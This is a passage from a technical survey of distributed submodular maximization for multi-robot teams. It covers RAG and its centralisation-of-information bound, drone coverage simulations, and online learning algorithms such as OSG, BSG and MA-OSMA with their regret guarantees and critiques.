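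Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the third count by 2,000 and the last by 100. Like CDCG's O(1/ε) rounds, these counts leave out the dependence on the size of the team and the shape of the network. In Rezazadeh and Kia's bound, T grows with n²d/ε and K with T², so the full count contains a factor of n⁶d³. The error of Zhang and colleagues' algorithms also depends on 1/(1 − β), a factor their table omits.

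*Adaptive Threshold-Driven Continuous Greedy Method for Scalable Submodular Optimization* (Rostami and Kia, 2026) reduces the number of strategies that agents must describe to one another. In ordinary continuous greedy, an agent must describe a strategy as soon as that strategy's probability becomes positive, and over many rounds this can happen to nearly every strategy. The paper's method gives each agent a short active list, and only strategies on it can gain probability. The agent adds its best remaining strategy only when the largest derivative on the list falls below a fraction τ of the largest among all its strategies.

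Each step then achieves at least a fraction τ of the best possible gain, so the guarantee is 1 − e^(−τ), apart from sampling and step-size errors. This guarantee exceeds one half only if τ is above 0.69. If the curvature c is low, 1 − c can replace τ in the formula, but the result is below the 1/(1 + c) that sequential greedy guarantees.

In a test with film ratings, the objective was the average rating that users gave to their favourite among the selected films.

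| Method | Films described to the team | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous greedy | 87 | 4.82 |
| Active lists, τ = 0.7 | 33 | 4.81 |
| Active lists, τ = 0.3 | 16 | 4.58 |

With τ = 0.7, the agents described 62 per cent fewer films with almost no loss, although the guarantee at that setting is only 50.3 per cent. This reduces only the messages, since each agent still estimates the derivatives of all its strategies to check the threshold. The method also needs a central server to collect the probabilities and send them back to the agents. Rostami and Kia leave a version for networks without a server to future work.

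## 2022 to 2026: deciding from neighbours' choices alone

In sequential greedy and the consensus methods, messages carry information about the whole team, so they get longer as the team grows. Xu and Tzoumas (2022) avoid this in *Resource-Aware Distributed Submodular Maximization* with the Resource-Aware distributed Greedy (RAG) algorithm. Each agent receives information only from its neighbours, and only about their own choices. Agents relay nothing, so every message contains one number or one strategy.

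Deciding from neighbours' choices alone saves time, but agents may duplicate choices they never hear about. The information-graph bounds allow for a loss that grows with the size of the team. The analysis of RAG instead measures how much the agents' choices overlap, which may be far less than the worst case.

### One run on a line of five drones

Agents that have not yet committed to a strategy repeat three steps.

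1. Each finds its strategy with the largest marginal gain, given the choices its neighbours have already committed to, and sends this gain to its neighbours.
2. An agent whose gain is higher than those of all its undecided neighbours commits to its strategy and sends it to them.
3. The others note any new choices they have received and return to step 1.

Suppose five drones hover in a line, each communicating only with the drones next to it, and f is the number of targets that at least one drone sees.

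- Drone 1 can see four targets, three of which drone 2 also sees, or two targets of its own.
- Drone 2 has only one view, which contains seven targets.
- Drone 3 can see five of drone 2's targets or four of its own.
- Drone 4 can see six targets, two of which drone 2 also sees, or five of its own.
- Drone 5 has only one view, which contains three targets of its own.

| Best gain | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Drone 3 | Drone 4 | Drone 5 |
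|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First iteration | 4 | 7, commits | 5 | 6, commits | 3 |
| Second iteration | 2, commits | – | 4, commits | – | 3, commits |

In the first iteration, drones 2 and 4 both have higher gains than their neighbours, so they commit at the same time. Drone 1's larger view would now add only one target and drone 3's would add none, so both switch to their own targets. The three remaining drones have no undecided neighbours, so they commit together.

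The team sees 20 targets, and the maximum is 21. Drone 4 calculated that it would add six targets but added only four, because it had not received drone 2's choice. Sequential greedy along the line also reaches 20, but it takes five turns and its last message lists four choices.

At least one agent commits in every iteration, because no other undecided agent can beat the one with the highest gain (agents can settle ties by number). RAG therefore needs at most 2n − 2 rounds of messages, half to share gains and half to share choices. It comes close to this limit when the agents form a line and their gains fall steadily along it, because each agent then has to wait for the one before it.

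RAG also runs on networks with one-way links and on disconnected networks, where an isolated agent commits to its own best strategy. But it requires synchronous communication and a network that stays fixed during a run. Xu and colleagues note that robots could act without waiting for everyone else to choose, but that the guarantees might then fail.

### Centralisation of information

Let xᵢ be the strategy that agent i commits to and Zᵢ the choices of all its non-neighbours. The agent's centralisation of information is

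coinᵢ = f({xᵢ}) − [f(Zᵢ ∪ {xᵢ}) − f(Zᵢ)],

the part of its strategy's value that non-neighbours also provide. Despite the name, a lower value is better. It is zero if the agent has no overlap with its non-neighbours, or if every other agent is a neighbour. In the five-drone example, drones 2 and 4 share two targets, so coin₂ and coin₄ are both 2 and the others are zero.

Xu and Tzoumas originally defined the quantity as the largest such overlap over all strategies the agents might choose, and proved that RAG reaches at least half of OPT minus the sum of these overlaps. The later version by Xu and colleagues uses the agents' actual choices and includes curvature:

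f(A) ≥ (OPT − c · Σᵢ coinᵢ) / (1 + c).

The curvature c here considers only joint choices with one strategy per agent, so overlap between two strategies of the same agent doesn't count.

The proof of the bound starts from the best joint choice O and replaces the optimal strategies with RAG's one at a time, in the order the agents committed. When agent i switches from oᵢ to xᵢ, the team loses what oᵢ was adding and gains what xᵢ now adds. Let eᵢ be the gain that agent i expected when it committed.

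- oᵢ was adding at most eᵢ, because agent i found xᵢ at least as good and the choices it knew about are all still in place.
- xᵢ now adds at least (1 − c) f({xᵢ}), by the definition of curvature, and this is at least (1 − c) eᵢ.

Each switch therefore costs at most c · eᵢ, and

OPT ≤ f(A) + c · Σᵢ eᵢ.

(The published proof instead adds RAG's strategies to O. With this definition of curvature, that step can fail when an agent's own two strategies overlap, but the result still holds.)

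The last step is to bound the sum of the expected gains. This sum exceeds f(A) only because agents count value that earlier non-neighbours already provide. Agent i's excess is at most coinᵢ if the choices it knows about cannot increase its overlap with those non-neighbours. This condition is second-order submodularity, which Corah and Michael needed for pairwise redundancy. Substituting f(A) + Σᵢ coinᵢ for the sum gives the bound.

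The objective must therefore be normalised, monotone, submodular and second-order submodular. Coverage meets these conditions, but mutual information may not. In the earlier example with two coloured boxes, suppose the agent that checks whether the colours match has access to only one of the other two readings. It calculates that its own reading will add one bit, but that reading adds nothing to the other two combined. Its centralisation of information is still zero, because any two readings are independent.

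If the objective is not second-order submodular and at least one agent does not hear from all the others, Xu and colleagues guarantee only 1 − c of OPT, the same as for agents that ignore one another.

### How far a camera needs to listen

An agent can't calculate its centralisation of information, coinᵢ, while it decides, because it doesn't know its non-neighbours' choices. It may still be able to bound coinᵢ from how far away they are. Suppose every drone has a circular field of view of radius r, centred on itself, and hears from every drone within a distance R. Drones more than 2r apart can't have overlapping fields of view, so if R is at least 2r, every coinᵢ is zero. The guarantee is then 1/(1 + c), the same as for sequential greedy when each agent knows all earlier agents' choices.

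For a shorter range, a non-neighbour can cover only the part of the drone's field of view that is more than R − r from its centre. The overlap is at most the area of this outer ring, π[r² − (R − r)²]. With r = 10 metres, the field of view is 314 square metres, and the bound is as follows.

| Communication range R | Largest possible overlap with non-neighbours |
|---|---|
| 20 m or more | 0 |
| 18 m | 113 m² |
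| 15 m | 236 m² |
| 10 m or less | 314 m² |

The published formula also covers ranges below r, but its values there are too low. At R = 0 it gives zero overlap, although a drone that receives no messages may duplicate another's entire view.

These distances are between the positions the drones choose, not the positions where they send messages. If each drone can fly up to 10 metres before taking its picture, two drones can end up 20 metres closer together, so the range needed for zero overlap rises from 20 to 40 metres.

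### Four distant drones and four crowded ones

Xu and colleagues compare their bound with the information-graph bounds using four drones that are too far apart for their views to overlap. If the drones have no communication links, the graph bounds guarantee only a quarter of OPT, while RAG's bound guarantees all of it because both the curvature and the summed overlap are zero.

The drones make the same choices in either case because each takes its own best view. The proof above doesn't use the rule that the highest gain goes first, so the new bound also holds for the local greedy rule in a fixed order. The bound improves from 1/4 to 1 only because it takes the objective into account.

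The graph bound can also be the stronger of the two. Suppose four drones are close together but cannot see each other's choices, and each can take either a common target or a private one, with every target worth 1. If all four take the common target, the team collects 1 out of a possible 4. Each coinᵢ is 1 and c = 1, so RAG's bound is (4 − 4)/2 = 0, while the graph bound guarantees a quarter of the optimum.

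RAG's bound is loose here partly because the sum counts the same overlap once for each drone involved. Xu and colleagues have not proved that the bound is tight for any given network and leave this to future work. For now, a team with two-way links can rely on whichever bound is higher. Both apply because two neighbours never commit at the same time and the later one always knows the earlier one's choice. For the line of five drones, the graph bound guarantees a quarter of OPT for any monotone submodular objective.

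### A guarantee measured after the run

The inequality OPT ≤ f(A) + c · Σᵢ eᵢ doesn't need second-order submodularity, and a team can evaluate it after a run by adding up the gains the agents expected. In the five-drone example, c = 1 and the expected gains sum to 22, so OPT is at most 42 and the team knows it has reached at least 48 per cent of it. The bound based on non-neighbours gives 40 per cent and requires knowing OPT.

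*Energy-Aware Distributed Task Allocation via Local Submodular Maximization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of guarantee to a related bidding method. Each agent bids its marginal gain for the best task it has enough energy to carry out, and competes only with neighbours that want the same task. The highest bidder commits, and the others bid again. The team reaches at least 1/(1 + η) of OPT, where η is the sum of the expected gains divided by f(A). In the worst case, η equals the number of agents that commit.

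In the published method, each agent's commitment reaches its neighbours one round late, after they have bid again. A neighbour can therefore commit to the same task without accounting for the overlap. The measured η includes the resulting loss.

In simulations with up to five agents and ten moving targets, the average utility was 0.721 when all agents could communicate. It fell to 0.717 when the communication range was 30 per cent of the workspace's diameter, and to 0.587 at 10 per cent. The small loss at 30 per cent is weak evidence that sparse communication works well, because the agents still had 84 per cent of their links.

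### Decision times

Xu and colleagues compare how long RAG and earlier methods take to make one joint decision. In the table, n is the number of agents, m the number of strategies per agent, k the largest number of neighbours, d the network's diameter and a the fractional independence number. Communication is measured in strategies sent over one link after another, except where the table says "numbers". Most entries omit constant factors.

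| Method | Evaluations of f | Communication | Guaranteed value | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues | n^2.5/ε | m · n^3.5/ε numbers | (1 − 1/e) OPT − ε | Connected, two-way |
| Rezazadeh and Kia | n²d/ε | m · n³d/ε numbers | (1 − 1/e − ε) OPT | Connected, two-way |
| Du and colleagues | About n² | About n² | (1/2 − ε) OPT | Connected, two-way |
| Liu and colleagues (2021), without attacks | mn² | n²d | OPT/2 | Connected, one-way allowed |
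| Corah and Michael (2018) | m/ε, at most mn | 1/ε², at most (n − 1)²/2 | (OPT − ε)/2 | All agents linked |
| Sequential greedy with depth-first search | mn | n² with two-way links, n³ with one-way links | OPT/2 | Connected |
| Local greedy rule | At most mn | n² | At least OPT/(a + 1) | Any |
| RAG | mk | n − 1 strategies and n − 1 numbers | (OPT − c · Σ coinᵢ)/(1 + c) | Any |

The entries for Du and colleagues are estimates from their experiments. The entries for the two consensus methods omit factors that depend on the objective and may also grow with the number of agents.

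The cubic time for sequential greedy is a worst case for networks with one-way links. Xu and Tzoumas (2024) derive it in *Performance-Aware Self-Configurable Multi-Agent Networks* by multiplying the roughly n² steps that such networks can require by the message size, which grows with n. With two-way links and a depth-first search, the time grows only as n². For 100 agents choosing in order along a line, sequential greedy sends 4,950 strategy descriptions one after another, and RAG sends at most 99, along with 99 numbers.

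With RAG, an agent re-evaluates its m strategies whenever a neighbour commits, so it makes no more than roughly mk evaluations. The team can wait longer than that. If the agents form a line and their gains fall steadily along it, each agent has to wait for the previous one to finish re-evaluating, and the team waits for about mn evaluations. Even then, RAG's total decision time grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

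### Covering roads with 15 and 45 drones

Xu and colleagues tested RAG in AirSim, a photorealistic simulator, which they extended to model delays between robots. Drones started close together over an unknown town and had to find and film as much road as possible. Before each move, a drone photographed its surroundings in eight directions. Each of its strategies was to fly 10 metres in one of those directions. Each picture covered about 35 by 26 metres of ground and took up 25 kilobytes after the drone had labelled and compressed it. A drone needed its neighbours' pictures to work out how much new road its own would add.

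In RAG, each drone received messages from its nearest k drones within 100 metres, with k between 0 and 7. The two baselines were ordinary sequential greedy, in which the drones chose along a random line with unlimited radio range, and a depth-first version, in which the network was a random line with 30 or 90 extra two-way links. The 15-drone tests ran for 300 seconds each, with 50 trials per method. The 45-drone tests, in which the drones started in three separate groups, ran for 500 seconds each, with 30 trials per method.

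Ordinary sequential greedy took the following times for one joint decision.

| Radio speed | 15 drones | 45 drones | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | About 2 s | About 60 s | 30 times |
| 0.25 megabits per second | About 14 s | About 850 s | 60 times |

RAG's decision time rose at most threefold, and RAG was up to three orders of magnitude faster than the baselines. Having three groups helped because drones in different groups could commit at the same time.

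Xu and colleagues interpret the baselines' steep increase as confirming cubic growth, but both baselines used two-way links, for which their analysis predicts quadratic growth, or about a ninefold increase from 15 to 45 drones. Message sizes may explain part of the difference from that prediction. At 0.25 megabits per second, one picture takes 0.8 seconds to send. If every drone forwards all the earlier pictures, a line of 45 drones needs 792 seconds for communication, close to the difference in measured time between the two radio speeds. The same calculation gives 84 seconds for 15 drones, but the measured difference was only about 12 seconds, which is consistent with one picture per message. The two tests also used different computers.

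RAG covered more road on average than both baselines when each drone had two or more neighbours, for both team sizes and both radio speeds. With one neighbour it did about as well as the baselines, and with none it did worse. Each further neighbour added less coverage but more delay.

Xu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for these diminishing returns. They prove that the guarantee measured after a run has approximately diminishing returns in the set of neighbours that choose first. The approximation error depends on the curvature c, and at c = 1 it can be as large as the value of an agent's best strategy, which makes the result uninformative in that case.

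Coverage within a fixed time depends on the speed of decisions as well as their quality. With 45 drones and the slow radio, sequential greedy needed 850 seconds for a decision in a 500-second test, so its low coverage there doesn't measure the quality of its choices. The comparison is fairer with 15 drones and the fast radio, but even there a two-second delay before every short flight reduces the number of moves.

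An earlier test by Xu and Tzoumas separates solution quality from speed better, because it did not simulate radio delays. It used ten robots on a grid of 2,500 points. Each robot had a sensing radius of 10 and a communication range of 15, so the areas sensed by robots that were not neighbours could overlap. The results are averages over 50 instances.

| Method | Points covered | Rounds of messages | Total computation time |
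|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 1,816 | 7.8 | 0.05 s |
| Sequential greedy with depth-first search | 1,745 | 13.4 | 0.02 s |
| CDCG | 1,774 | 100 | 1,434 s |

RAG covered 4 per cent more than sequential greedy, although its robots knew less about one another's choices. Letting robots with high gains commit first may have helped, but the test doesn't isolate this effect. CDCG, the consensus method of Robey and colleagues, was much slower because it had to estimate gradients by sampling.

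### Exploring terrain round by round

*Mobility-Budget-Constrained Submodular Maximization for Distributed Semantic Multi-Robot Exploration* (Yao, Garimella and colleagues, 2026) uses RAG for ground robots that map different types of terrain. Each robot keeps a probability for each terrain type, such as grass or mud, in every map cell. In each round, the robot does the following:

1. It groups the unexplored cells at the edge of its map into possible destinations.
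2. It finds the cheapest path to each destination, counting difficult terrain and turns as costs, and discards paths that exceed its budget.
3. It uses RAG to choose one of the remaining paths by how much the path should reduce the map's uncertainty.
4. It follows the path for a short time, updates its map and exchanges observations with any robots in range.

Step 2 lists every path a robot can choose, so the robot can find its best path exactly. When robots commit in turn with full communication, the usual guarantee of one half therefore applies to the expected information gain in each round. With limited communication, Yao and colleagues apply the bound of Xu and colleagues to each round. This bound also requires second-order submodularity, but Yao and colleagues argue only that their objective is monotone and submodular.

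A guarantee for each round compares the team's paths with the best paths for that round, given the current map. It doesn't extend to the whole exploration, because a team that does well in every round may still miss a better long-term plan.

The first tests used five robots on a grid, with a sensor range of 10 cells and a communication range of 20. The communication range was twice the sensor range, as in the camera case, but a robot observes cells all along its path, so two non-neighbours can still observe the same cells. In ten runs, the full method covered 94 per cent of the accessible cells, compared with 80 per cent for robots that always went to the nearest unexplored area. Those robots ignored both information gain and their teammates, so the difference doesn't show how much RAG contributed.

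A larger budget gave the robots more paths to choose from but did not always improve coverage, which peaked at 95 per cent with a budget of 1.25 and fell to 82 per cent with 2.75. Yao and colleagues suggest that robots with large budgets chose long paths and then replanned before collecting the information they had expected.

Yao and colleagues next tested coordination rules on four wheeled robots exploring a photorealistic outdoor simulation. They changed only the rule, keeping the mapping, costs and budgets the same, and found no statistically distinguishable difference in coverage or map accuracy between RAG, four other rules and no coordination. They ran each version only three times, so they could have missed a moderate difference. All five rules did almost always stop robots from picking the same target, which happened about once every five rounds without coordination.

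They then compared the complete method with the other rules in their original forms, which ignored terrain costs and the budget. The complete method covered 149,000 cells on average over five runs. The next best rule, which assigns each unexplored area to the nearest robot, covered 143,000, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The other rules exceeded the budget on 85 to 98 per cent of their paths, while the complete method never did.

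These tests did not compare decision times, where RAG has its clearest advantage, and a team of four is too small to show much of that advantage. All the evidence for RAG in these studies comes from simulations. Yao and colleagues plan to test their method on real robots and with different communication networks.

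## 2023 to 2025: objectives revealed only after the agents act

All the algorithms described so far need to evaluate f before the agents choose. This isn't always possible when drones track moving targets, because the value of a move depends on where the targets go in the meantime. A motion model can predict this for some targets, but not for one with unknown intentions or one that flees when a drone comes close. *Online Submodular Coordination with Bounded Tracking Regret* (Xu, Zhou and Tzoumas, 2022) therefore gives each time step t its own objective fₜ, which the agents learn only after acting. The strategy sets stay the same, so the agents can learn from experience which strategies to prefer.

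### Regret

Let Aₜ be the team's joint choice at step t and Oₜ the best joint choice for fₜ. Over T steps, the team's regret is

α · Σₜ fₜ(Oₜ) − Σₜ fₜ(Aₜ).

The fraction α is there because finding the best joint choice is NP-hard even when the agents know fₜ in advance. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per step goes to zero, so the team's average value eventually reaches at least a fraction α of the best possible average.

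This benchmark can change at every step, so the difference is called tracking regret or dynamic regret. Static regret uses an easier benchmark, the single joint choice that would have been best over all T steps. If a target spends 50 steps on the left and then 50 on the right, a drone that always watches the left sees it 50 times. The drone has no static regret (with α = 1), because no fixed choice does better, but its tracking regret is 50.

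Matthew Streeter and Daniel Golovin published an online version of greedy choice in 2008 and, with Andreas Krause, extended it to assignment problems in 2009. They replaced each greedy decision with a learning algorithm and measured performance against the fixed benchmark. The later work on robots keeps this design but uses the changing benchmark, which suits moving targets better.

Even the changing benchmark uses the objectives as they arose, although an evasive target might have gone elsewhere if the robots had moved differently. It is also based on the best next move from the robots' actual positions, so a team with no regret may still have moved into a bad position.

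With full feedback, each agent can work out afterwards what any of its strategies would have added to the objective. Drones that see every target can do this by replaying the step with different moves. With bandit feedback, an agent learns only the reward of the strategy it picked. For example, a drone with a narrow field of view can't tell how many targets it would have seen elsewhere.

### The learner on each agent

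With full feedback, an agent can use multiplicative weights. It gives each strategy a weight and repeats three steps.

1. It draws a strategy with probability proportional to its weight.
2. When it learns the rewards, it multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(γr), where r is that strategy's reward, between 0 and 1, and γ is the learning rate.
3. It takes a small fraction of the total weight and divides it equally among all the strategies.

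The third step lets the agent switch strategies sooner when the best one changes. Suppose a drone can look left or right and γ is 0.5. The target stays on the left for 100 time steps, then moves to the right. Without the third step, the drone needs another 100 time steps before it is as likely to look right as left. If it redistributes 1 per cent of the weight each time, it needs eight.

A higher learning rate makes the agent react faster, which helps if the best strategy changes often. The agent doesn't know in advance how often that will change, so it runs several copies of its learning algorithm with different rates (ten copies for a run of 1,000 steps). A second set of weights favours the copies that have done best.

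### Online sequential greedy

A single learner for the whole team would need a weight for every joint choice, which is practical only for the smallest teams. Online Sequential Greedy (OSG), by Xu, Zhou and Tzoumas, instead gives each agent its own learner. At every step, the agents do the following:

1. Each draws a strategy from its own learner and carries it out.
2. All agents observe fₜ.
3. The agents pass their choices along a fixed order, so that agent i knows the choices of agents 1 to i − 1.
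4. Agent i computes the marginal gain that each of its strategies would have had given those choices, and passes these gains to its learner as rewards.

The proof modifies the one for sequential greedy, which relies on agent i's strategy xᵢ being at least as good as its optimal strategy oᵢ. Here this can fail. Let ρᵢ be the marginal gain of oᵢ minus that of xᵢ, both given the choices of agents 1 to i − 1. Then

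fₜ(Oₜ) ≤ 2 fₜ(Aₜ) + Σᵢ ρᵢ.

Over all steps, the sum of ρᵢ is the regret of agent i's own learner. For α = 1/2, the team's regret is therefore at most half the sum of the learners' regrets. Xu and colleagues show that its expected value grows no faster than

√(nT(Δ + n)),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here Δ counts how often an agent's optimal strategy changes from one step to the next, summed over all agents. The curvature argument for sequential greedy also works here and raises α to 1/(1 + c), the ratio that Zhang and colleagues give for OSG.

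Under the full formula, the guarantee takes effect slowly. The table is for two agents with four strategies each. Each strategy is worth at most 1, so half of OPT is at most 1 per step, and a bound above 1 guarantees nothing.

| Steps | Bound on average regret, no changes | Bound on average regret, ten changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 1.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

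Robots can gather experience faster by deciding more often. If the targets follow paths fixed in advance, deciding twice as often doubles T but adds few changes to Δ, so the average regret falls. This doesn't work for targets that keep reacting. For example, if every agent's optimal strategy changes every ten steps, Δ is nT/10 and the bound grows in proportion to T. Sharma, Navsalkar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimistic Distributed Submodular Coordination with Applications to Multi-Target Tracking with Multiple Robots* that the later methods BSG and MA-OSMA, described below, have the same weakness.

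Xu, Zhou and Tzoumas simulated two robots chasing two targets that moved forward at 1 unit per second. The robots could see both targets exactly but had no model of how the targets moved. The objective was the sum, over the two targets, of 1 divided by the distance to the nearest robot. The table gives the average distance from a target to the nearest robot over 50 runs.

| Decisions per second | Straight paths | Noisy rectangular paths |
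|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 units | 8 units |
| 20 | 1 unit | 4 units |
| 50 | 0.3 units | 2 units |

In another test, the targets dodged whenever a robot came within 1.5 units. Xu, Zhou and Tzoumas compared OSG with a simple rule that runs sequential greedy on the previous step's objective. In one run, robots using OSG triggered 31 dodges, compared with 20 for the simple rule, and their average distances to the targets were 20 per cent smaller after the first 30 seconds. The researchers acknowledge that the simple rule does better when targets don't react, because the objective then barely changes between steps. Learning from the whole history is worthwhile mainly when the last step is misleading or the agents observed too little of it.

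### Learning from one reward

*Bandit Submodular Maximization for Multi-Robot Coordination in Unpredictable and Partially Observable Environments* (Xu, Lin and Tzoumas, 2023) adapted OSG to bandit feedback. In its algorithm, Bandit Sequential Greedy (BSG), each agent learns only the marginal gain of the strategy it took, given the choices of the agents before it. BSG needs one new evaluation of fₜ per agent per step, whereas OSG needs one for every strategy.

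The agent fills in the missing rewards with estimates. It assigns a reward of 1 to every strategy it did not take. If it took a strategy that had probability p and earned r, it assigns that strategy 1 − (1 − r)/p. For example, if p = 0.25 and r = 0.6, the estimate is −0.6. The agent takes this strategy a quarter of the time and assigns it 1 otherwise, so the average estimate is 0.75 · 1 + 0.25 · (−0.6) = 0.6, the true reward. In practice the agent adds a small constant to p, which prevents extreme estimates for rare strategies and slightly encourages exploration.

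The main term of the regret bound grows as √(nmT(Δ + n)), where m is the largest number of strategies any agent has. With m = 8, the agents therefore need about eight times as many steps as under full feedback to reach the same average regret.

The published proof of BSG's bound has a gap. Like OSG, BSG runs several copies of the learner because how often the optimal strategies will change isn't known in advance. The proof bounds the loss from choosing between copies as if their true rewards were available, but the agent has only estimates, which can be far below zero. The bound still follows from earlier results if the designer knows the number of changes and sets a single learning rate to match.

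BSG also requires that agents can measure the value they actually achieved. They can count the targets in view, but they cannot measure the distance from every target to its nearest drone, because some targets may be unseen. In their simulations, Xu, Lin and Tzoumas therefore used an objective that applies a fixed penalty for each target out of view.

They tested two robots, each with a sensor range of 150 metres, against two, three or four targets. With three targets and ten decisions per second, the robots failed to close in. With 50 or 100 decisions per second, the distances from the three targets to their nearest robots added up to less than 100 metres. BSG also did better than a greedy rule based on the previous step, whether or not the targets fled. When the targets spread out, the greedy rule followed one group and permanently lost the others, while BSG could return to strategies that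 had worked before. Sometimes the robots swapped targets so that the faster robot followed the faster target, although neither knew the targets' speeds.

### Commands and forecasts

BSG is designed for arbitrary changes, which makes it too cautious if someone can predict what the targets will do. *Leveraging Untrustworthy Commands for Multi-Robot Coordination in Unpredictable Environments* (2023) covers robots that also receive external commands, which may be arbitrarily bad. Its algorithm, MetaBSG, uses an additional bandit learner to learn whether following the commands or following BSG works better.

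In Sharma and colleagues' more gradual use of forecasts, each agent temporarily adjusts its weights before drawing a strategy, as if the forecast rewards had already arrived. It then updates the stored weights using only the true rewards, so a bad forecast affects just one step. The regret bound now depends on the total forecast error and can grow more slowly than T even if the optimal strategies change at every step.

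In simulations with 20 and 50 robots, a quarter of the targets evaded the robots. The new algorithm, which also drops OSG's fixed order, tracked targets 70 per cent more closely than OSG. It beat a version of OSG that used forecasts in the same way by 27 per cent with 20 robots and 39 per cent with 50, so much of the improvement over OSG came from the forecasts.

### Replacing the chain of messages

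In both OSG and BSG, all agents can act at once, but they must pass their choices down the whole chain before the next step. With 20 agents and 50 decisions per second, 19 messages must be sent one after another within 20 milliseconds. The guarantee improves when agents decide more often, but a longer chain reduces how often they can decide. If agents instead learn from only some of the earlier choices, α falls to 1/(1 + a), where a is the fractional independence number of the information graph.

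Zhang and colleagues avoid the chain by combining online learning with the consensus methods described earlier. In their Multi-Agent Online Surrogate Mirror Ascent (MA-OSMA), every agent keeps a probability for each of the team's strategies.

1. It draws a strategy from its own probabilities and carries it out.
2. It exchanges lists with its neighbours and takes a weighted average.
3. When fₜ becomes available, it draws a random set of strategies and computes the marginal gain of each of its own strategies relative to this set.
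4. Starting from the averaged list, it raises the probabilities of its own strategies in proportion to these gains. If they then sum to more than 1, it replaces them with the nearest valid probabilities.

A variant, MA-OSEA, replaces the last step with multiplicative weights, so it doesn't have to find the nearest valid list. Like OSG's learner, it also mixes in a small uniform share.

Both need full feedback about an agent's own strategies. They also require more knowledge of the other agents than OSG does, because the random set in step 3 can include strategies that nobody carried out, and the agent must know enough about those strategies to evaluate fₜ.

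### How the weighted gradient raises the guarantee

Step 3 determines the guarantee. If the agents drew the random set directly from their probabilities, they would follow the gradient of F and could get stuck, as in the example with two halls. For the current probabilities x and any other valid probabilities y,

(y − x) · ∇F(x) ≥ F(y) − (1 + c) F(x).

At a stopping point, the left side is zero or negative for every y, which gives the ratio 1/(1 + c).

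Zhang and colleagues instead use the weighted gradient described earlier,

w(x) = ∫₀¹ e^(c(z−1)) ∇F(zx) dz.

To estimate it, an agent draws z with density proportional to e^(c(z−1)) and includes each strategy in the set with z times its usual probability. The agent then multiplies the gains by (1 − e^(−c))/c.

The exponential weight makes an unwanted term cancel. Let I be the integral of e^(c(z−1)) F(zx) over z from 0 to 1. The inequality behind continuous greedy, y · ∇F(zx) ≥ F(y) − cF(zx), gives

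y · w(x) ≥ (1 − e^(−c))/c · F(y) − cI,

and integration by parts gives

x · w(x) = F(x) − cI.

Subtracting the second from the first removes I and leaves

(y − x) · w(x) ≥ (1 − e^(−c))/c · F(y) − F(x).

Every stopping point therefore reaches at least (1 − e^(−c))/c of the maximum. The inequality also holds when the objective changes. If y is the best choice at step t, the right side is that step's regret and the left side is linear in y. Online gradient methods can keep the sum of these linear terms small even when each objective is revealed only after the choice is made.

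For α = (1 − e^(−c))/c, the regret bound grows with

√(C · T/(1 − β)).

C measures how much the best joint choice changes over the T steps. Each switch by an agent counts twice, for the strategy it drops and the one it takes up, so C is 2Δ. β is the eigenvalue that describes the network in the bound for CDCG. The abstract calls it the spectral gap, which normally means 1 − β. On the ring with weights of one third, the network multiplies the bound by about 2.8 for ten agents and 28 for a hundred. The formula also omits factors that grow with the number of agents.

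To achieve this bound, the designer must set the step size using C and β, and C depends on the future. OSG avoids this by running learners with several rates. Both new algorithms also need the curvature c as an input, although setting c = 1 is always safe and guarantees 63 per cent.

### Twenty agents and thirty targets

Zhang and colleagues simulated 20 agents pursuing 30 targets for 2,500 steps over 50 seconds. Each agent chose one of eight directions and a speed of 5, 10 or 15 units per second, so it had 24 strategies. The objective was the same as in the OSG tests. Some targets moved at random, some followed paths with occasional turns, and some fled at 15 units per second when an agent came within 20 units. The number of fleeing targets was 3, 9 or 15.

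Over five runs, both algorithms collected clearly more value on average than OSG in all three cases. They also kept more targets within 5 units of an agent. The results were similar whether each agent was linked to all the others or to only four on average.

This is encouraging for sparse networks, but the test was easier than it sounds. The random targets picked a new direction 50 times a second, so most of their movement cancelled out. Over the whole run, such a target typically ended about 8 units from where it started, while even a slow agent could travel 250 units. In the case with the fewest fleeing targets, 24 of the 30 targets moved like this. The simulation also ignored radio delays. A list of 480 probabilities takes about 1.9 kilobytes. A 0.25-megabit-per-second radio needs 61 milliseconds to send that, about three times the length of a step.

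### Objectives that are only approximately submodular

*Effective Policy Learning for Multi-Agent Online Coordination Beyond Submodular Objectives* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to objectives whose returns don't always diminish. The multilinear extension is unsuitable for these objectives because it averages over random sets, including some in which an agent uses two strategies at once. Suppose an agent can take either of two readings, which are worth 1 together but nothing alone. If each is included independently with probability one half, the extension equals one quarter, although the agent can take only one reading and so always gets nothing.

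The policy-based extension is the expected value of the objective when each agent draws at most one strategy from its own probabilities. For any objective, it equals the team's average performance. Its derivative with respect to a strategy's probability is that strategy's expected marginal gain given the other agents' draws, so an agent can still estimate it by sampling.

The diminishing-returns ratio α measures how close an objective is to submodular, with α = 1 meaning submodular. It equals 1 minus the inverse curvature defined by Biggs and colleagues, and is unrelated to the α in the regret. Plain gradient ascent guarantees α²/(1 + α²) of the best value at a stopping point. Weighting the gradients by e^(α(z−1)) raises this to 1 − e^(−α).

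| Ratio α | Sequential greedy, objective known in advance | Plain gradient | Weighted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (submodular) | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 20% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 1% | 10% |

A second result covers a broader class of objectives, described by two ratios, γ and u. For any group of strategies that the team could add to its current set, the strategies' separate gains must sum to at least γ times the group's joint gain, and the gains each would have if added last must sum to at most u times the joint gain. The guarantee is γ²(1 − e^(−φ))/φ, where φ = u(1 − γ) + γ². It is 63 per cent for γ = u = 1 and 14 per cent for γ = 0.5 and u = 2.

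The first algorithm, MA-SPL, otherwise works much like MA-OSMA and has a regret bound of the same form. For submodular objectives, it also reaches 1 − c/e, the best possible ratio for total curvature c. Each agent weights the gradients as if c were 1 and adds a bonus to each strategy's estimated gain. The bonus is 1/e times the gain the strategy would have if every other strategy of every agent were already in the set. Sviridenko and colleagues also treated that gain as a separate part of the value. The agents don't need to know c, but they have to evaluate fₜ on the whole team's strategies.

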